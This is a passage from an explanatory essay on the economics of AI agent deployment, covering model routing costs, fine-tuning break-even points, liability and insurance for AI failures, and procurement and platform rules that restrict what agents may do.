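0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $7 = $2.20

That is 69% less than using the large model for everything. The company saves less if the small model makes more mistakes or if the software sends it tasks that are too hard.

A small model can be a generalist. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained the first version of Sol with methods similar to those it used for Astra, and offers it for a wide range of work. Sending tasks to different models narrows the range of work each one handles without narrowing its training.

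Fine-tuning becomes attractive when a company repeats one task millions of times. Suppose a small fine-tuned model makes as many mistakes as a general one, but costs $180,000 more to build and saves two cents per request. The company would recover the extra cost after nine million requests, but 100,000 requests would save it only $2,000. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that fine-tuned an open model to maintain computing infrastructure because the team had a lot of work and already owned the hardware.

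The need for a fast reply can have the same effect. Of the four teams whose agents had to answer within a fixed time, three had trained or fine-tuned a model. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, but small models usually answer faster, and a customer on the telephone won't wait a minute for a reply.

#### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people, so reliability is worth more to it. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised. A company that expects to pay for such mistakes has a reason to forbid its chatbot from discussing discounts, or to make it quote approved text.

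A 2024 European Union directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses, so it usually wouldn't cover a wrong refund.

Insurance lets a company pay a regular premium instead of bearing the risk of being sued. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for claims brought against companies because an AI tool performed worse than expected, as Hasan and colleagues describe. Other insurers moved away from the risk. From January 2026, standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A company whose policy excludes these claims has to bear the losses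 itself or buy a separate policy.

An insurer has to estimate how often a system will fail and what each failure will cost. Those estimates are easier to make for an agent that only answers questions about deliveries than for one that can do anything in a customer's accounts. Insurance could therefore make narrow deployment cheaper, although a general system with a long record of few claims might also be cheap to insure. Neither the Lloyd's policies nor the Verisk clauses set a price according to the number of tasks.

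#### Procurement rules and closed doors

Large buyers often have rules about what outside software may do. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the company had to limit what the agent could do or where it could be used, because the agent had to fit older systems and existing security and compliance requirements. For example, a general agent capable of handling payroll can't do so if the company's rules keep it out of the payroll system.

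Governments can have a similar effect when they buy AI. A White House memo of April 2025 gave American federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for uses of AI with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing the AI before deployment and assessing its intended purpose, and an agency has to stop any use that doesn't comply. As with medical devices, rules tied to a particular use make each added use more expensive, even if the same model handles them all.

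Even an assistant sold as able to do everything can use other companies' websites only as those companies allow. Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them, and that Amazon doesn't allow Muse to shop on its site. Security is an obvious reason for a bank to refuse. Amazon may also have a commercial reason, since a shopper who sends an agent sees fewer of its advertisements.
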